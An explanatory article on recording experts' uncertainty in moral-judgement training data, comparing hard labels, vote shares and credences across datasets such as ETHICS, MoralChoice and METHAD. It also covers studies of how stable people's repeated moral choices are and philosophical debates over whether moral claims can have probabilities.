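# Using probabilistic labels to record uncertainty in moral judgements

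## Moral judgements as training labels

To teach a computer model to judge whether an action is right, researchers usually collect short descriptions of actions, ask people for a verdict on each, and adjust the model until its output matches the verdicts. This work belongs to machine ethics, the branch of AI research that tries to give systems some capacity for moral judgement. Most datasets in this field record only a yes or no for each action, not how sure the person was. A probabilistic label includes that information. Someone who thinks an action is probably permissible, but is far from sure, can give a number such as 0.6, and the model can learn from that number.

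### From a case to a training example

A 71-year-old woman in hospital has sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and refuses antibiotics. She was confused overnight, and her doctors cannot tell whether she has capacity, meaning the ability to understand and weigh the choice. An expert, here meaning a person whose moral judgement serves as training data, reads this description and judges that treating her against her refusal is "permissible". The description is the input, usually written *x*, and the answer is the label, *y*. Together they form one training example.

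A model can learn only from what is in the text, so the text has to include everything that bears on the moral judgement. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) makes this an explicit assumption of ETHICS, the widely used dataset it introduces, which has more than 130,000 examples. ETHICS labels "I broke into a building" as wrong, although a firefighter might have an excellent reason to do it.

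The usual tool for learning from such pairs is a discriminative model, which maps a described case directly to probabilities over the possible answers. If the model is a neural network for language, it first converts the words into a long list of numbers, and its last layer reduces the list to a score for each answer. During training, a program compares the resulting probabilities with the label and computes a penalty (usually cross-entropy, which is large when the labelled answer got a low probability). It then adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the penalty. After many thousands of these adjustments, the model can score cases that nobody has labelled. The model does not represent how cases arise, such as how often confused patients refuse antibiotics, so it returns a probability for any text, including text quite unlike its training cases.

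### From scores to probabilities

A raw score can be any number, positive or negative, so it needs converting. With two possible answers one score *z* is enough, and the sigmoid function squeezes it into the range between 0 and 1:

$$p(\text{permissible} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5, a score of 0.2 into 0.55, and a score of 3 into 0.95. The same change in score therefore shifts the probability a lot near the middle and very little near the ends. The score can often be read as the net case for one option over the other. *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments* (Sivill, 2019) uses a model of this kind for drivers who must choose between two lanes with people in both. The model adds up weighted features of each outcome, such as whether a child or an old man is in the way, subtracts one total from the other,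 and passes the difference through a sigmoid to get the probability that a given person would swerve.

With three or more answers, the model produces one score per answer and the softmax function converts them all together:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, trained a model called Delphi to classify everyday actions as morally positive, discretionary (up to the individual) or negative. Suppose a classifier with these three classes gives an action scores of 1, 0.5 and −1. Softmax converts the scores to probabilities by taking their exponentials (2.72, 1.65 and 0.37) and dividing each by their sum, which gives 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08. With only two classes, softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the difference between the scores.

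Some versions divide every score by a constant, the temperature, before exponentiating. At a temperature of 2, the same three scores give 0.47, 0.36 and 0.17, which is a flatter spread in the same order.

Softmax makes any list of scores add up to 1, whatever the scores measure. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) used it to express how much weight doctors and language models place on four values of medical ethics: autonomy, the patient's interests, avoiding harm, and justice. The four numbers describe priorities, not the chance that an answer is correct, even though they look just like a classifier's output.

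### The kinds of label

Suppose ten experts consider the sepsis case, and seven answer "permissible" and three "impermissible". Each answer is a hard label, which names a single answer without recording confidence. The majority label is the one most experts chose, here "permissible". An answer's vote share is the fraction of experts who chose it when each could choose only one. Here the vote shares are 0.7 for "permissible" and 0.3 for "impermissible".

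One of the seven, a clinical ethicist, would say if asked that she is about 60 per cent sure. Her credence, or degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1, is therefore about 0.6. A probabilistic label, or soft label, spreads a total of 1 over the possible answers. Here it might be 0.7 and 0.3 if the dataset's builder uses the vote share, or 0.6 and 0.4 if the label records only this ethicist's credence. A hard label is the limiting case, with 1 on one answer and 0 on the other.

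Vote share and credence are different quantities, though they are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1. A vote share of 0.7 could come from ten people who are all certain of their answers, or from ten who all find the case nearly even. Which number a moral label should record depends on what the probability is supposed to mean.

### How moral datasets got their labels

ETHICS excluded doubtful cases by design. Hendrycks and colleagues had several crowd workers relabel each scenario and discarded those with low agreement. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), which uses the dataset, gives four out of five as an example of the threshold. For longer stories, Hendrycks and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong, and kept only those with at least 100 votes and 95 per cent agreement.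 The sepsis case, with its seven-to-three split, would have failed either test.

The same team also gathered about 1,000 contested posts and tested whether a model's uncertainty could be used to distinguish them from clear ones. The best of three models scored 69 per cent on a measure where guessing scores 50, and the other two scored 58 and 56. The models were small by today's standards, and the test does not show that the filtering caused the low scores. However, the models were trained only on clear cases, so they had no contested examples to learn from.

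MoralChoice does include hard cases, with 680 scenarios in which neither action is clearly better alongside 687 in which one is. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) built it for *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* to survey language models, not to train them, but its labelling is typical of the field. The team also collected auxiliary labels for whether each action breaks any of ten moral rules, for example by directly resulting in a death or intentionally deceiving someone. Three paid annotators answered each question, and the majority answer became the label. On the ambiguous scenarios they could select "Unsure", but their instructions included "please try to choose definitive answers as much as possible".

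All three annotators agreed on 83 per cent of the rule labels for the clear scenarios and on 70 per cent for the ambiguous ones. For roughly three in ten labels in the ambiguous set, then, at least one annotator answered differently or was unsure, and the majority label alone doesn't show this. For about 5 per cent, no two annotators gave the same answer, presumably because one of them had picked "Unsure". The annotators were judging whether an action breaks a rule, which one would expect to be easier than judging whether it is right all things considered. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) later reused only those ambiguous scenarios where the annotators agreed that exactly one of the two actions breaks the rule in question.

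More recent work still mostly uses binary labels. Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, merged ETHICS with two other collections into a set of 421,662 samples. One of these, UniMoral, had ratings from 1 to 5. Zeng and Mai converted ratings of 1 and 2 to 0, converted 4 and 5 to 1, and discarded every 3. This gave mild and firm approval the same label and removed the undecided responses.

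The labels in the everyday-morality part of ETHICS also changed meaning. The 2020 dataset labelled short scenarios as either "clearly wrong" or "not clearly wrong". In 2026, Zeng and Mai swapped the 0s and 1s to match the other sources, with 1 meaning "morally correct". Their version therefore labels actions as morally correct when the original labelled them only as not clearly wrong.

Zeng and Mai then trained a classifier on these labels to fill the gaps in the merged set. It outputs either "acceptable" or "wrong", using a probability cutoff of 0.5, so the labels it added don't record how uncertain it was. But for a second set of labels, covering themes such as care and fairness, they kept a five-step scale. The version of their model that took the order of the steps into account did better than plain classification, with a weighted F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.53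 against 0.49.

Using a majority label isn't necessarily a mistake. It is easy to produce and to check a model against, and some researchers are careful about how they interpret it. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), in which three people judged each item, treats the majority label as a pragmatic point of comparison, "not as moral ground truth". The problem arises when a model is trained on the label without that caveat.

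### Experts, crowd workers and forum users

The obvious experts for a hospital system are clinical ethicists and doctors. For a study of moral language, they are coders who have trained on a written scheme. Calling them experts means only that they know the kind of case, or the task, well enough for their answers and doubts to be worth recording, not that they have special access to moral truth.

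Most of the evidence on moral labels comes from other people, such as crowd workers, who take short paid tasks online, often with no background in the subject. Crowd workers are affordable. Labelling for MoralChoice employed about 100 annotators and cost $4,600 in total. They are also a narrow group. Jiang and colleagues describe the 1.7 million judgements behind Delphi as coming primarily from educated, white crowd workers in the United States.

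Forum users are volunteers who choose which stories to comment on. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) drew on 684,360 comments about 22,451 dilemmas posted to a Reddit forum. It kept only the verdicts that the poster was or was not in the wrong, and dropped the under 2 per cent that said everyone was in the wrong, no one was, or there was not enough information. Sivill questions whether players of the Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars that had drawn over 30 million responses by 2017, take the questions seriously, and what they do when they get bored. Sivill therefore used a laboratory driving study instead, which 201 people completed.

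In one small comparison, experienced annotators labelled passages differently from less experienced ones. For *The Moralization Corpus* (2025), five people marked the same 150 passages as moralizing or not. The two student assistants marked 23 or 24 per cent as moralizing, while the three more experienced researchers averaged 38 per cent and agreed more with one another. Experience here meant long familiarity with the project's definitions, so the result concerns how consistently people apply a scheme, not their moral insight.

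Trained annotators still disagree. In *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026), 23 trained coders marked the moral themes in tweets and reached only low to moderate agreement. Chandak and colleagues gave 25 doctors 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. One dilemma was whether to discharge a psychiatric patient or hold the patient involuntarily. In 24 of the 50 dilemmas, no more than 70 per cent of the doctors chose the same option. The researchers selected hard cases, so the result shows that professionals can be as divided as a crowd, but not how often doctors disagree in ordinary practice.

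Carelessness is also not a good general explanation for disagreements about moral judgements. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people answered several questions about the same 100 dilemmas. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.92 on what would benefit the person described, but only 0.32 to 0.36 on which action to prefer. Careless people would have disagreed about both.

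The math for combining answers and training on them is the same for crowds and experts. But the amount of disagreement, and the share of it that is noise, may well differ between the two groups, so figures from Reddit are weak evidence about an ethics committee.

### Where doubt can drop out

Doubt about the sepsis case can be kept or lost at four steps between the experts on the ward and the system's final output. Doubt lost at an early step is hard to restore later, because no training method can recover a credence that nobody asked the experts to report.

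1. Asking. If the form offers only "permissible" and "impermissible", the ethicist's 0.6 turns into a plain yes. A form with room for a number keeps it.
2. Combining. Seven answers against three can become the single label "permissible", or stay as 0.7 and 0.3. The people building the dataset can also drop the case as too contested, and then the model never meets it.
3. Training. The training program can push the model's output for this case towards 1, or towards 0.7.
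4. Deciding. With a decision threshold of 0.5, a system that acts on the output treats the patient against her will at 0.51 exactly as it would at 0.99. With a rule for referral, it can pass the close cases to a person.

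## What a yes-or-no answer leaves out

On a form with only two boxes, an expert ticks whichever answer she thinks likelier. Her label *y* then depends on her credence *c* in "permissible" only through which side of one half it falls on:

$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{if } c < 0.5 \end{cases}$$

An expert who gives a probability of 0.51 is almost undecided, and one who gives 0.99 has hardly any doubt, yet the dataset records both as 1. Experts who give 0.49 and 0.51 hold practically the same opinion but get opposite labels.

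### Two cases with the same votes

Two invented cases show how this affects a group's answers. In Case A, a woman learns that she carries a gene for a serious heart condition and forbids her doctor to tell her brother, who may carry it too. The doctor considers telling him anyway. In Case B, a man who is fully able to make his own decisions asks his doctors to switch off the ventilator that keeps him alive. Five experts judge whether it is permissible to tell the brother in Case A and to switch off the ventilator in Case B.

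| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Credences in "permissible" | 0.55, 0.60, 0.55, 0.65, 0.40 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.95, 0.25 |
| Answers on a yes-or-no form | yes, yes, yes, yes, no | yes, yes, yes, yes, no |
| Vote share for "permissible" | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Majority label | permissible | permissible |
| Mean credence | 0.55 | 0.80 |

The two cases have identical votes but different underlying opinions. In Case A, no expert is far from the middle, and the one who voted no is only 0.15 away from her nearest colleague, so there is a lot of doubt but little disagreement. In Case B, four experts are nearly certain, and the fifth thinks they are probably wrong. A model trained on the vote share or the majority label gets the same target for both cases.

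In Case A the vote share is 0.25 higher than the mean credence. In Case B the two figures match only by luck. Rounding the four yes voters' credences up to 1 adds 0.25 in total, and rounding the dissenter's 0.25 down to 0 subtracts the same amount.

### Adding more experts

Asking more people does not always recover the uncertainty that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (Collins, Bhatt and Weller, 2022) gives an example. If every annotator is 51 per cent sure that a picture shows one thing and 49 per cent sure that it shows another, they all name the likelier one, so the votes are unanimous and show none of their uncertainty. Adding more annotators with the same credence would only make the result look more certain.

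The same limit applies to any vote. If a share *v* of the experts say yes, their credences lie somewhere between 0.5 and 1, and everyone else's lie between 0 and 0.5. The mean credence can therefore be anywhere in this range:

$$\frac{v}{2} \;\le\; \text{mean credence} \;\le\; \frac{1+v}{2}$$

If 80% of experts vote "permissible", their mean credence could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. This range is always half the scale wide, no matter how many experts vote. The mean can even fall on the opposite side of 0.5 from the majority vote. For example, if four experts have a credence of 0.55 and one has a credence of 0.05, they vote four to one for "permissible", but their mean credence is 0.45.

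Real groups usually do better than this worst case, because people's credences differ and a close case puts some of them on each side. Suppose the credences in a large group form a bell curve around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.1. Then about 69 per cent vote yes, which shows that the case is contested. But if the standard deviation is only 0.05, about 84 per cent vote yes. The more closely people agree that a case is nearly even, the more one-sided their vote becomes. The vote share depends on both how close the case is and how much the voters' credences vary, so nobody can work out either one from the vote share alone.

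For the picture data, an earlier project had collected one hard label per person from about 50 annotators for each image. Collins and colleagues instead asked about six annotators per image for percentages, mostly for images on which the earlier annotators had disagreed. The spread of labels across the possible answers was correlated between the two sets at about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The hard labels therefore captured much of the uncertainty, but this took more than eight times as many people. Medical ethics is very different from recognising a frog in a blurry photograph, and few hospitals could find 50 clinical ethicists to judge each case.

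The Condorcet jury theorem also supports using larger groups. If voters judge independently and each is right more than half the time, the majority is right more often than a single voter and approaches certainty as the group grows. When each voter is right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time in a group of five and about 98 per cent in a group of 101. In *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, Schuster and Kilov (2025) discuss the theorem as a reason for trusting crowds. They accept that crowds can train good systems for tasks such as recognising faces, but deny that this success carries over to controversial moral questions. Even if it did, the theorem only concerns whether the majority picks the right side. It does not measure how strong the case for that side is, which is what Case A lacks.

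### Two medical advisers and their labels

The first developers of ethics software for hospitals used definite answers, partly because their methods required them. MedEthEx, which Anderson, Anderson and Armen presented in 2006, advised on one kind of dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a beneficial treatment and the staff must decide whether to accept or challenge the refusal.

As Schuster and Kilov describe the training, a medical ethicist went through a series of scenarios. She rated how strongly each possible response engaged duties such as respect for autonomy and avoiding harm, then marked the response she thought right, all things considered, but she could not grade that verdict. The program searched for a rule that reproduced all her verdicts. It needed a definitive verdict for every training case and could not learn from two trainers who disagreed, because no single rule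 can return both "accept" and "challenge" for the same case with the same ratings.

METHAD, a later system from the Technical University of Munich, covers more kinds of dilemma and gives graded advice. *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a small network of named concepts, such as patient autonomy, with weighted connections between them. The user enters up to twenty facts about a case, and the network returns a number from 0 (strongly against the treatment) to 1 (strongly for it). A search procedure tuned the weights so that the outputs came close to human solutions. The dataset had 69 cases in total, taken from published collections.

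Those human solutions were probably binary labels. The article describes each label as a recommendation for or against the treatment, on the ground that supervised training "requires definite answers". The project page, *METHAD*, likewise defines the label as whether human ethicists endorsed or rejected the treatment. However, to explain how they scored the system, Meier and colleagues imagine an output of 0.45 and an ethicists' judgement of 0.6, a value that a yes-or-no label could never have. The article doesn't explain the 0.6. Perhaps some labels were graded, or perhaps the number is only an illustration, but the two explicit descriptions are stronger evidence than one example.

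Some of them also began as estimates. When a published case had no preferred solution, the institute's ethics team entered the decision that clinical ethics committees would "most likely" take. Recording that estimate as a definite answer leaves out the chance that committees would decide otherwise, just as a yes-or-no form leaves out the doubt of an expert who is only 51 per cent sure.

Meier and colleagues recommend using the graded output to spot borderline cases that need more scrutiny. Looking back in *Large Language Models versus Fuzzy Cognitive Maps for Solving Moral Dilemmas* (2026), Meier also calls the advice fine-grained, with 0.13 signalling strong opposition and 0.97 strong approval. But if the labels were binary, an output of 0.55 reflects how the network balances competing considerations, not the ethicists' doubts about similar cases. The considerations may well be closely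 balanced where ethicists are unsure, but the published test does not show this, because it cut the outputs at 0.5 before comparing them with the verdicts. The two agreed in 75 per cent of unseen cases.

Definite answers were also less necessary than the article suggests. A procedure that searches for outputs close to a given number can use 0.6 as its target as easily as 1, and methods exist for training on probabilistic labels.

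### Asking the same person again

The argument so far assumes that an unsure expert gives the same answer every time. If her answers vary, repeated yes-or-no questions can reveal her doubt. For example, if an expert with a credence of 0.6 says yes six times out of ten, anyone can recover the 0.6 from her answers. In a large enough group, one vote from each expert would be enough to estimate the mean credence. If everyone in Case A said yes with a probability equal to their credence, the expected share of yes votes would be 0.55, the same as the mean credence.

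In simulations for *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues distinguish two reasons people's answers can vary, preference noise and response noise. With preference noise, the weight a person gives to each consideration shifts from one occasion to the next. With response noise, her values stay fixed but her choices vary more when two options are close, which makes it the helpful kind for measuring doubt.

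Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, measured how much people's answers vary. They recruited 30 people online for one study and 82 for another, and asked them to choose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. Participants saw facts such as how many years of life each patient would gain, how many dependants each had, and how long each had waited. Participants could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients.

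Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and twice per session in the larger study. The researchers shuffled the order of the facts and swapped the patients' positions so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs. They intended three of these pairs to be easy and three to be controversial. Many participants dropped out, and the analysis covers the 19 people in one study and 52 in the other who gave at least half of the 600 requested answers.

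Stability here means the share of the time that a person chose the patient she chose more often, so it runs from 50 to 100 per cent. On the uncontroversial pairs it was about 99 per cent in both studies. The controversial pairs in the larger study gave these results:

| Controversial pair | Choices for patient A | Average stability | Mean seconds, usual answer | Mean seconds, changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
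| First | 63% | 86% | 10.0 | 11.4 |
| Second | 53% | 86% | 9.1 | 13.7 |
| Third | 72% | 88% | 9.1 | 12.4 |

In the smaller study, only one of the three pairs intended to be controversial divided people, and answers to that pair were 90 per cent stable. The paper's abstract gives the rate of changed answers on controversial pairs as 10 to 18 per cent, but its discussion section gives 10 to 15 per cent, which fits the results for the individual pairs better. In the larger study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

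Carelessness is a poor explanation for the changed answers. In the larger study, participants could go back when asked to confirm each choice, but did so less than 2 per cent of the time. They also spent longer on the answers that departed from their usual choice. The amount of information doesn't explain the changes either, since one of the easy pairs differed on five facts, as many as each controversial pair, and answers to it were still 99 per cent stable.

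The best predictor of stability was how close the two patients were by the participant's own weighting of the facts. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each participant gave to each fact, used those weights to score each patient, and treated a smaller gap between the scores as a sign of a harder choice. On the controversial pairs, participants with smaller gaps gave less stable answers (a rank correlation of 0.54).

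However, the study inferred difficulty from participants' choices, including those on the repeated pairs, rather than asking them how difficult they found each pair, so the measure is partly circular. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, avoids this by estimating the weights only from pairs that each person saw once. Its 404 participants, tested over three to five sessions, again gave less stable answers on pairs that were closer for them, and modestly less stable answers when they took longer. On average, they changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 per cent of the time.

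Repeated answers show that people do waver, mostly on close cases. But they waver too little for their answer frequencies to be treated as credences. Choices on the second pair in the table split 53 to 47, yet the average participant gave her usual answer 86 per cent of the time. Most of that split came from people who consistently disagreed with one another, and the rest from individuals who wavered. Someone with a credence of 0.55 may still say yes nine times in ten. Neither study asked for credences, so neither shows how credences relate to answer frequencies.

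Changed answers can also mean something other than doubt. An expert who says no in the first five sessions and yes in the last five may have changed her mind after thinking it through, while one who goes back and forth is probably torn or tired. Both have a stability of 50 per cent. *Moral Change or Noise?* found signs of several patterns, including people who came to rely on fewer facts over time and people who kept shifting the weight they gave to each. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not show why someone changed, and that researchers also need to collect people's reasons.

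### How people describe being undecided

An interview study of the same kind of decision gives more insight into those reasons. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues asked 20 members of the US public to talk through three choices between kidney patients. They took two of the pairs from Boerstler and colleagues because people had often changed their minds about them. The interviewees split 14 to 6 on one and 12 to 8 on the other. Six of the 20 expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and four changed an opinion during the interview.

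In the pair that split 12 to 8, one patient had a dependant and ten years to gain, and the other had no dependants and twenty years to gain. One interviewee called the choice really difficult and, "in a spot of indecisiveness", chose the patient with twenty years to gain. Another felt that the pros and cons cancelled out, and chose the patient with the dependant because that patient had waited longer. Their votes differ, but in conversation both sounded close to undecided, and each used a different fact to break the tie. A third interviewee chose the patient with the dependant, then added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." On the other pair, one person found that everything she cared about favoured the same patient and decided quickly, but a form would have recorded her choice in the same way as these hesitant ones.

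The interviewees were also undecided for different reasons. Four wanted more information about the patients, which they said might change their answer. One tried to award points to each patient and could not decide when the totals were equal. Another said at first that working hours should not matter, then began to treat them as a sign of how good a patient's life would be after the transplant.

A credence would have shown how unsure each of them was, but not why, since a 0.55 could come from missing facts or from a clash of values. They were also lay people discussing pairs that the researchers had picked for being difficult, so the counts are weak evidence of how often a clinical ethicist feels this way.

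### The case for yes-or-no questions

One advantage of yes-or-no questions is speed. In the larger kidney study, the median time for a repeated pair was six seconds. Collins and colleagues report that their richer labels took significantly more time per answer, but their format asked for more than the single number needed for a moral question with two possible answers. Annotators gave a percentage for the most likely of ten labels, could add a runner-up with its own percentage, and ticked every label that was definitely wrong.

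Yes-or-no answers also stop being faster if people have to answer the same question repeatedly to measure their doubt. In Boerstler and colleagues' larger study, only 29 of the 82 people gave all 600 answers. In the 2025 follow-up, 132 of the 1,410 participants completed all five sessions with valid responses. A busy consultant is far more likely to give one number than to answer the same question on ten different days.

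A yes depends on how sure someone wants to be before saying it. This weakens another argument for yes-or-no labels, that everyone understands "yes" in the same way, whereas one person's 0.7 may be another person's 0.85. The rule at the start of this section put the cutoff at one half, which is natural when an expert has to favour one of two patients. But a cautious expert might call an action permissible only if her credence is above 0.6. If all five experts did so, Case A would get one yes and four noes, and its majority label would change to "impermissible", while Case B would still get four yeses. The unstated cutoff matters most in close cases, where the label is already least informative.

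The remaining argument is that yes-or-no labels reduce noise. People use numerical scales differently, some avoiding the ends and others rounding everything to 0, 50 or 100. A form with two boxes prevents this, but it adds noise of another kind. Suppose an expert's credence in a case varies from day to day around 0.55, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If she reports a number, it is typically off by about 0.1. If she ticks a box, she answers "impermissible" on about 31 per cent of days, and each switch moves the label by a full 1. For an expert whose credence varies by the same amount around 0.95, the box almost never changes. In the kidney data, too, answers were almost perfectly stable on easy pairs and switched noticeably on hard ones. The kidney experiments recorded only choices, so they can't show which format is noisier overall, which depends on how badly people use the scale.

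For clear cases, a yes-or-no answer is enough. Boerstler and colleagues reach a similar view. They say that asking once is adequate when there is good reason to expect clear preferences, or when 80 to 90 per cent stability will do, but not for a policy on who gets a kidney. However, it is hard to know in advance which cases are clear. In their studies, responses to the pairs with near-unanimous votes were also about 99 per cent stable, but the researchers had designed those pairs so that one patient was ahead on almost every count. A dataset builder with only a handful of votes on an unfamiliar case can't be sure that the case is clear, and would need a form that lets the experts express doubt.

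## What the probability in a moral label stands for

A form that asks experts for a number has to make clear what the number measures. If an action is labelled 0.7 for "this is wrong", the 0.7 could be one expert's credence that the action is wrong, or the share of experts who voted "wrong". It could also measure how seriously wrong the action is, how likely the facts are to be ones that would make it wrong, or how much weight someone gives to ethical theories that condemn it. All five fit on a scale from 0 to 1, and a model can be trained on any of them without producing an error.

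### Five numbers for Case A

In Case A, where a doctor considers telling a patient's brother about her gene against her wishes, one of the five experts has a credence of 0.60 that telling him is permissible. If "wrong" means "not permissible", the expert's credence that telling him is wrong is 0.40.

Suppose she also thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the brother already knows about the gene from his own doctor. In that case, telling him would break the sister's confidence for nothing and would clearly be wrong. If he doesn't know, her answer depends on which ethical theory is right, and she gives equal weight to three. Deontology judges actions by duties and rules, and she thinks it forbids breaking the confidence. Consequentialism judges actions by their outcomes, and virtue ethics by what a person of good character would do. She thinks both would allow the doctor to speak. She also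 considers telling the brother a fairly minor wrong, if it is wrong at all, because the doctor is trying to save a life.

| What the number measures | Question that asks for it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Credence | "How likely is it, in your view, that telling the brother is wrong?" | 0.40 |
| Vote share | "Is telling the brother wrong, yes or no?" (to all five experts) | 0.20 |
| Degree of wrongness | "If telling him is wrong, how wrong is it, from 0 (trivial) to 1 (as bad as anything a doctor could do)?" | 0.30 |
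| Doubt about the facts | "How likely is it that the brother already knows?" | 0.10 |
| Weight of theories | "How likely is each of these theories to be right, and which of them condemn telling a brother who doesn't know?" | 0.33 |

Her credence already contains her doubt about the facts and her doubt about the theories. If her weights for the theories don't depend on the facts, the general rule is

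$$P(\text{wrong}) = \sum_f \sum_t P(f)\,P(t)\,w(t,f)$$

where *f* runs over the possible facts, *t* runs over the theories, and *w* is 1 if the theory condemns the action given those facts and 0 if it doesn't. For this expert, the sum is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × ⅓ = 0.40. Few real experts would do this arithmetic, and many have moral doubts without subscribing to any theory. But the split matters even when nobody calculates it, because a phone call could settle whether the brother knows. If he doesn't, her credence in "wrong" should fall to 0.33, and if he does, it should rise to 1. No phone call will tell her whether deontology is correct.

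Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make the same distinction between doubt about the world and moral doubt. Their example is an automated moderator that must decide whether to remove a famous war photograph of a naked child. It may not know who will see the post or why someone shared it, which is doubt about the facts. Moral doubt can concern which features of the photograph matter, how much each one counts, and how good the overall balance must be before leaving the post up is acceptable. The weight of theories may not capture doubt about this last question. Two experts could agree on everything that speaks for and against telling the brother, and still disagree about the threshold for "permissible".

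Baum and Slavkovik also combine the two kinds of doubt in a formula that averages the moral value of an option over possible situations and moral views, weighted by their probabilities. If each view returns only 1 or 0, the result is a credence like the one above. If each view returns a degree of wrongness, the result mixes confidence with seriousness. For the expert in Case A, it would be 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12, if the wrong is equally minor whether or not the brother knows. Someone who was certain that telling him is wrong, but rated the wrong at only 0.12, would get the same number. This figure can help in choosing what to do, but as a label it doesn't show which of the two opinions the expert held.

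People can confuse credence with degree of wrongness even without a formula, because either could answer the question "how wrong is this?" An expert may be 99 per cent sure that a doctor shouldn't take a hospital pen home, but rate the seriousness of the offence at 0.01. In Case B, the one expert who objects to switching off the ventilator has a credence of only 0.75 that it is wrong, but may think it comes close to killing if it is wrong. On a rating scale from "very wrong" to "very right", each person has to guess whether "very" refers to confidence or seriousness.

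### Whether a moral claim can have a probability

Moral realists believe that there is a fact about whether telling the brother is wrong, even though no test shows it in the way a blood test would show whether he carries the gene. On their view, a credence of 0.40 that telling him is wrong is a degree of belief that something is the case, just as a credence of 0.5 that he carries the gene is. Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, point out that this makes comparisons across subjects straightforward. A person can be surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than that an action is right only if it maximises happiness, since both are degrees of belief on one scale.

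Credence is usually explained through the odds at which someone would bet. Nobody could settle a bet on Case A, but a doctor who cares about doing right and speaks to the brother while in doubt takes a similar risk. Under realism, the number therefore has a clear meaning, though there is no way to check it. The expert with a credence of 0.60 in "wrong" could be closer to the truth than the other four.

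Expressivists hold that someone who calls an action wrong is expressing an attitude, such as disapproval, rather than describing a fact. Smith (2002), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty and Motivation*, argued that this view cannot account for moral doubt. As Lenman (2003) sets out the argument in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, moral judgements vary in certitude (how confident the person is), importance (how much she thinks is at stake) and robustness (how stable her confidence is when she learns more). A desire or a feeling of disapproval varies only in its strength and its stability over time. If strength represents importance and stability represents robustness, nothing is left to represent certitude.

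Smith considered treating a moral judgement as a desire to have a certain desire. The strength of one desire could then represent certitude and the strength of the other importance. He objected that it is arbitrary which desire represents which. The proposal also gets motivation wrong. The person actually has only the outer desire, so the stronger outer desire would always win. In practice, a faint suspicion that something terrible is at stake sometimes, but not always, outweighs near-certainty about something minor.

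Lenman replies with an account that he offers as possible, without claiming it is true. On this account, an expert's certitude is her confidence that a cleverer and fully informed version of herself would want the doctor to stay silent, and importance is how strongly that version would want it. This turns moral doubt into an ordinary credence about a psychological question, and suggests a wording for a form: "How likely is it that you would still call this wrong if you knew all the facts and had thought it through?"

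But people can also wonder whether their better selves would be mistaken. In *Fallibility for Expressivists*, Beddor presses Andy Egan's version of this objection against a closely related account by Simon Blackburn. A woman who believes that eating meat is wrong can coherently add that her belief might be mistaken even if she would still hold it with full information and after careful reflection. But if "mistaken" just means that she would give up the belief under those conditions, she has contradicted herself.

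Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, argues that expressivists already need the extra structure for another reason. They have to explain what moral words mean inside longer sentences, such as negations and conditionals, which is known as the Frege–Geach problem. For example, they have to explain how not thinking that an action is wrong differs from thinking that it is not wrong. One solution treats a moral judgement as favouring some further response, such as blame. Not favouring blaming the doctor is then different from favouring not blaming the doctor. Sepielli uses the same two layers to answer Smith. Certitude is how strongly the expert favours blame, and importance is how severe the blame would be. An expert who is unsure whether telling the brother is a grave wrong weakly favours blaming the doctor severely.

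Two of the problems Bykvist and Olson raise for this account bear directly on labels. First, belief has a natural maximum, certainty, but there is no limit to how strongly someone can favour something, and without a maximum 0.7 has no meaning. Sepielli fixes the top of the scale by supposing that everyone is fully in favour of "blaming or not blaming", since every action is either wrong or not wrong. Bykvist and Olson find this absurd, because a person who strongly favours blame would have to favour even more strongly something that will happen whatever she does. Second, attitudes can weaken for reasons unrelated to certainty. Someone who becomes depressed may be less in favour of praising charity work, yet no less sure that it is right. By the same reasoning, a consultant who fills in a form at the end of a night shift may care less about the brother without being any less certain.

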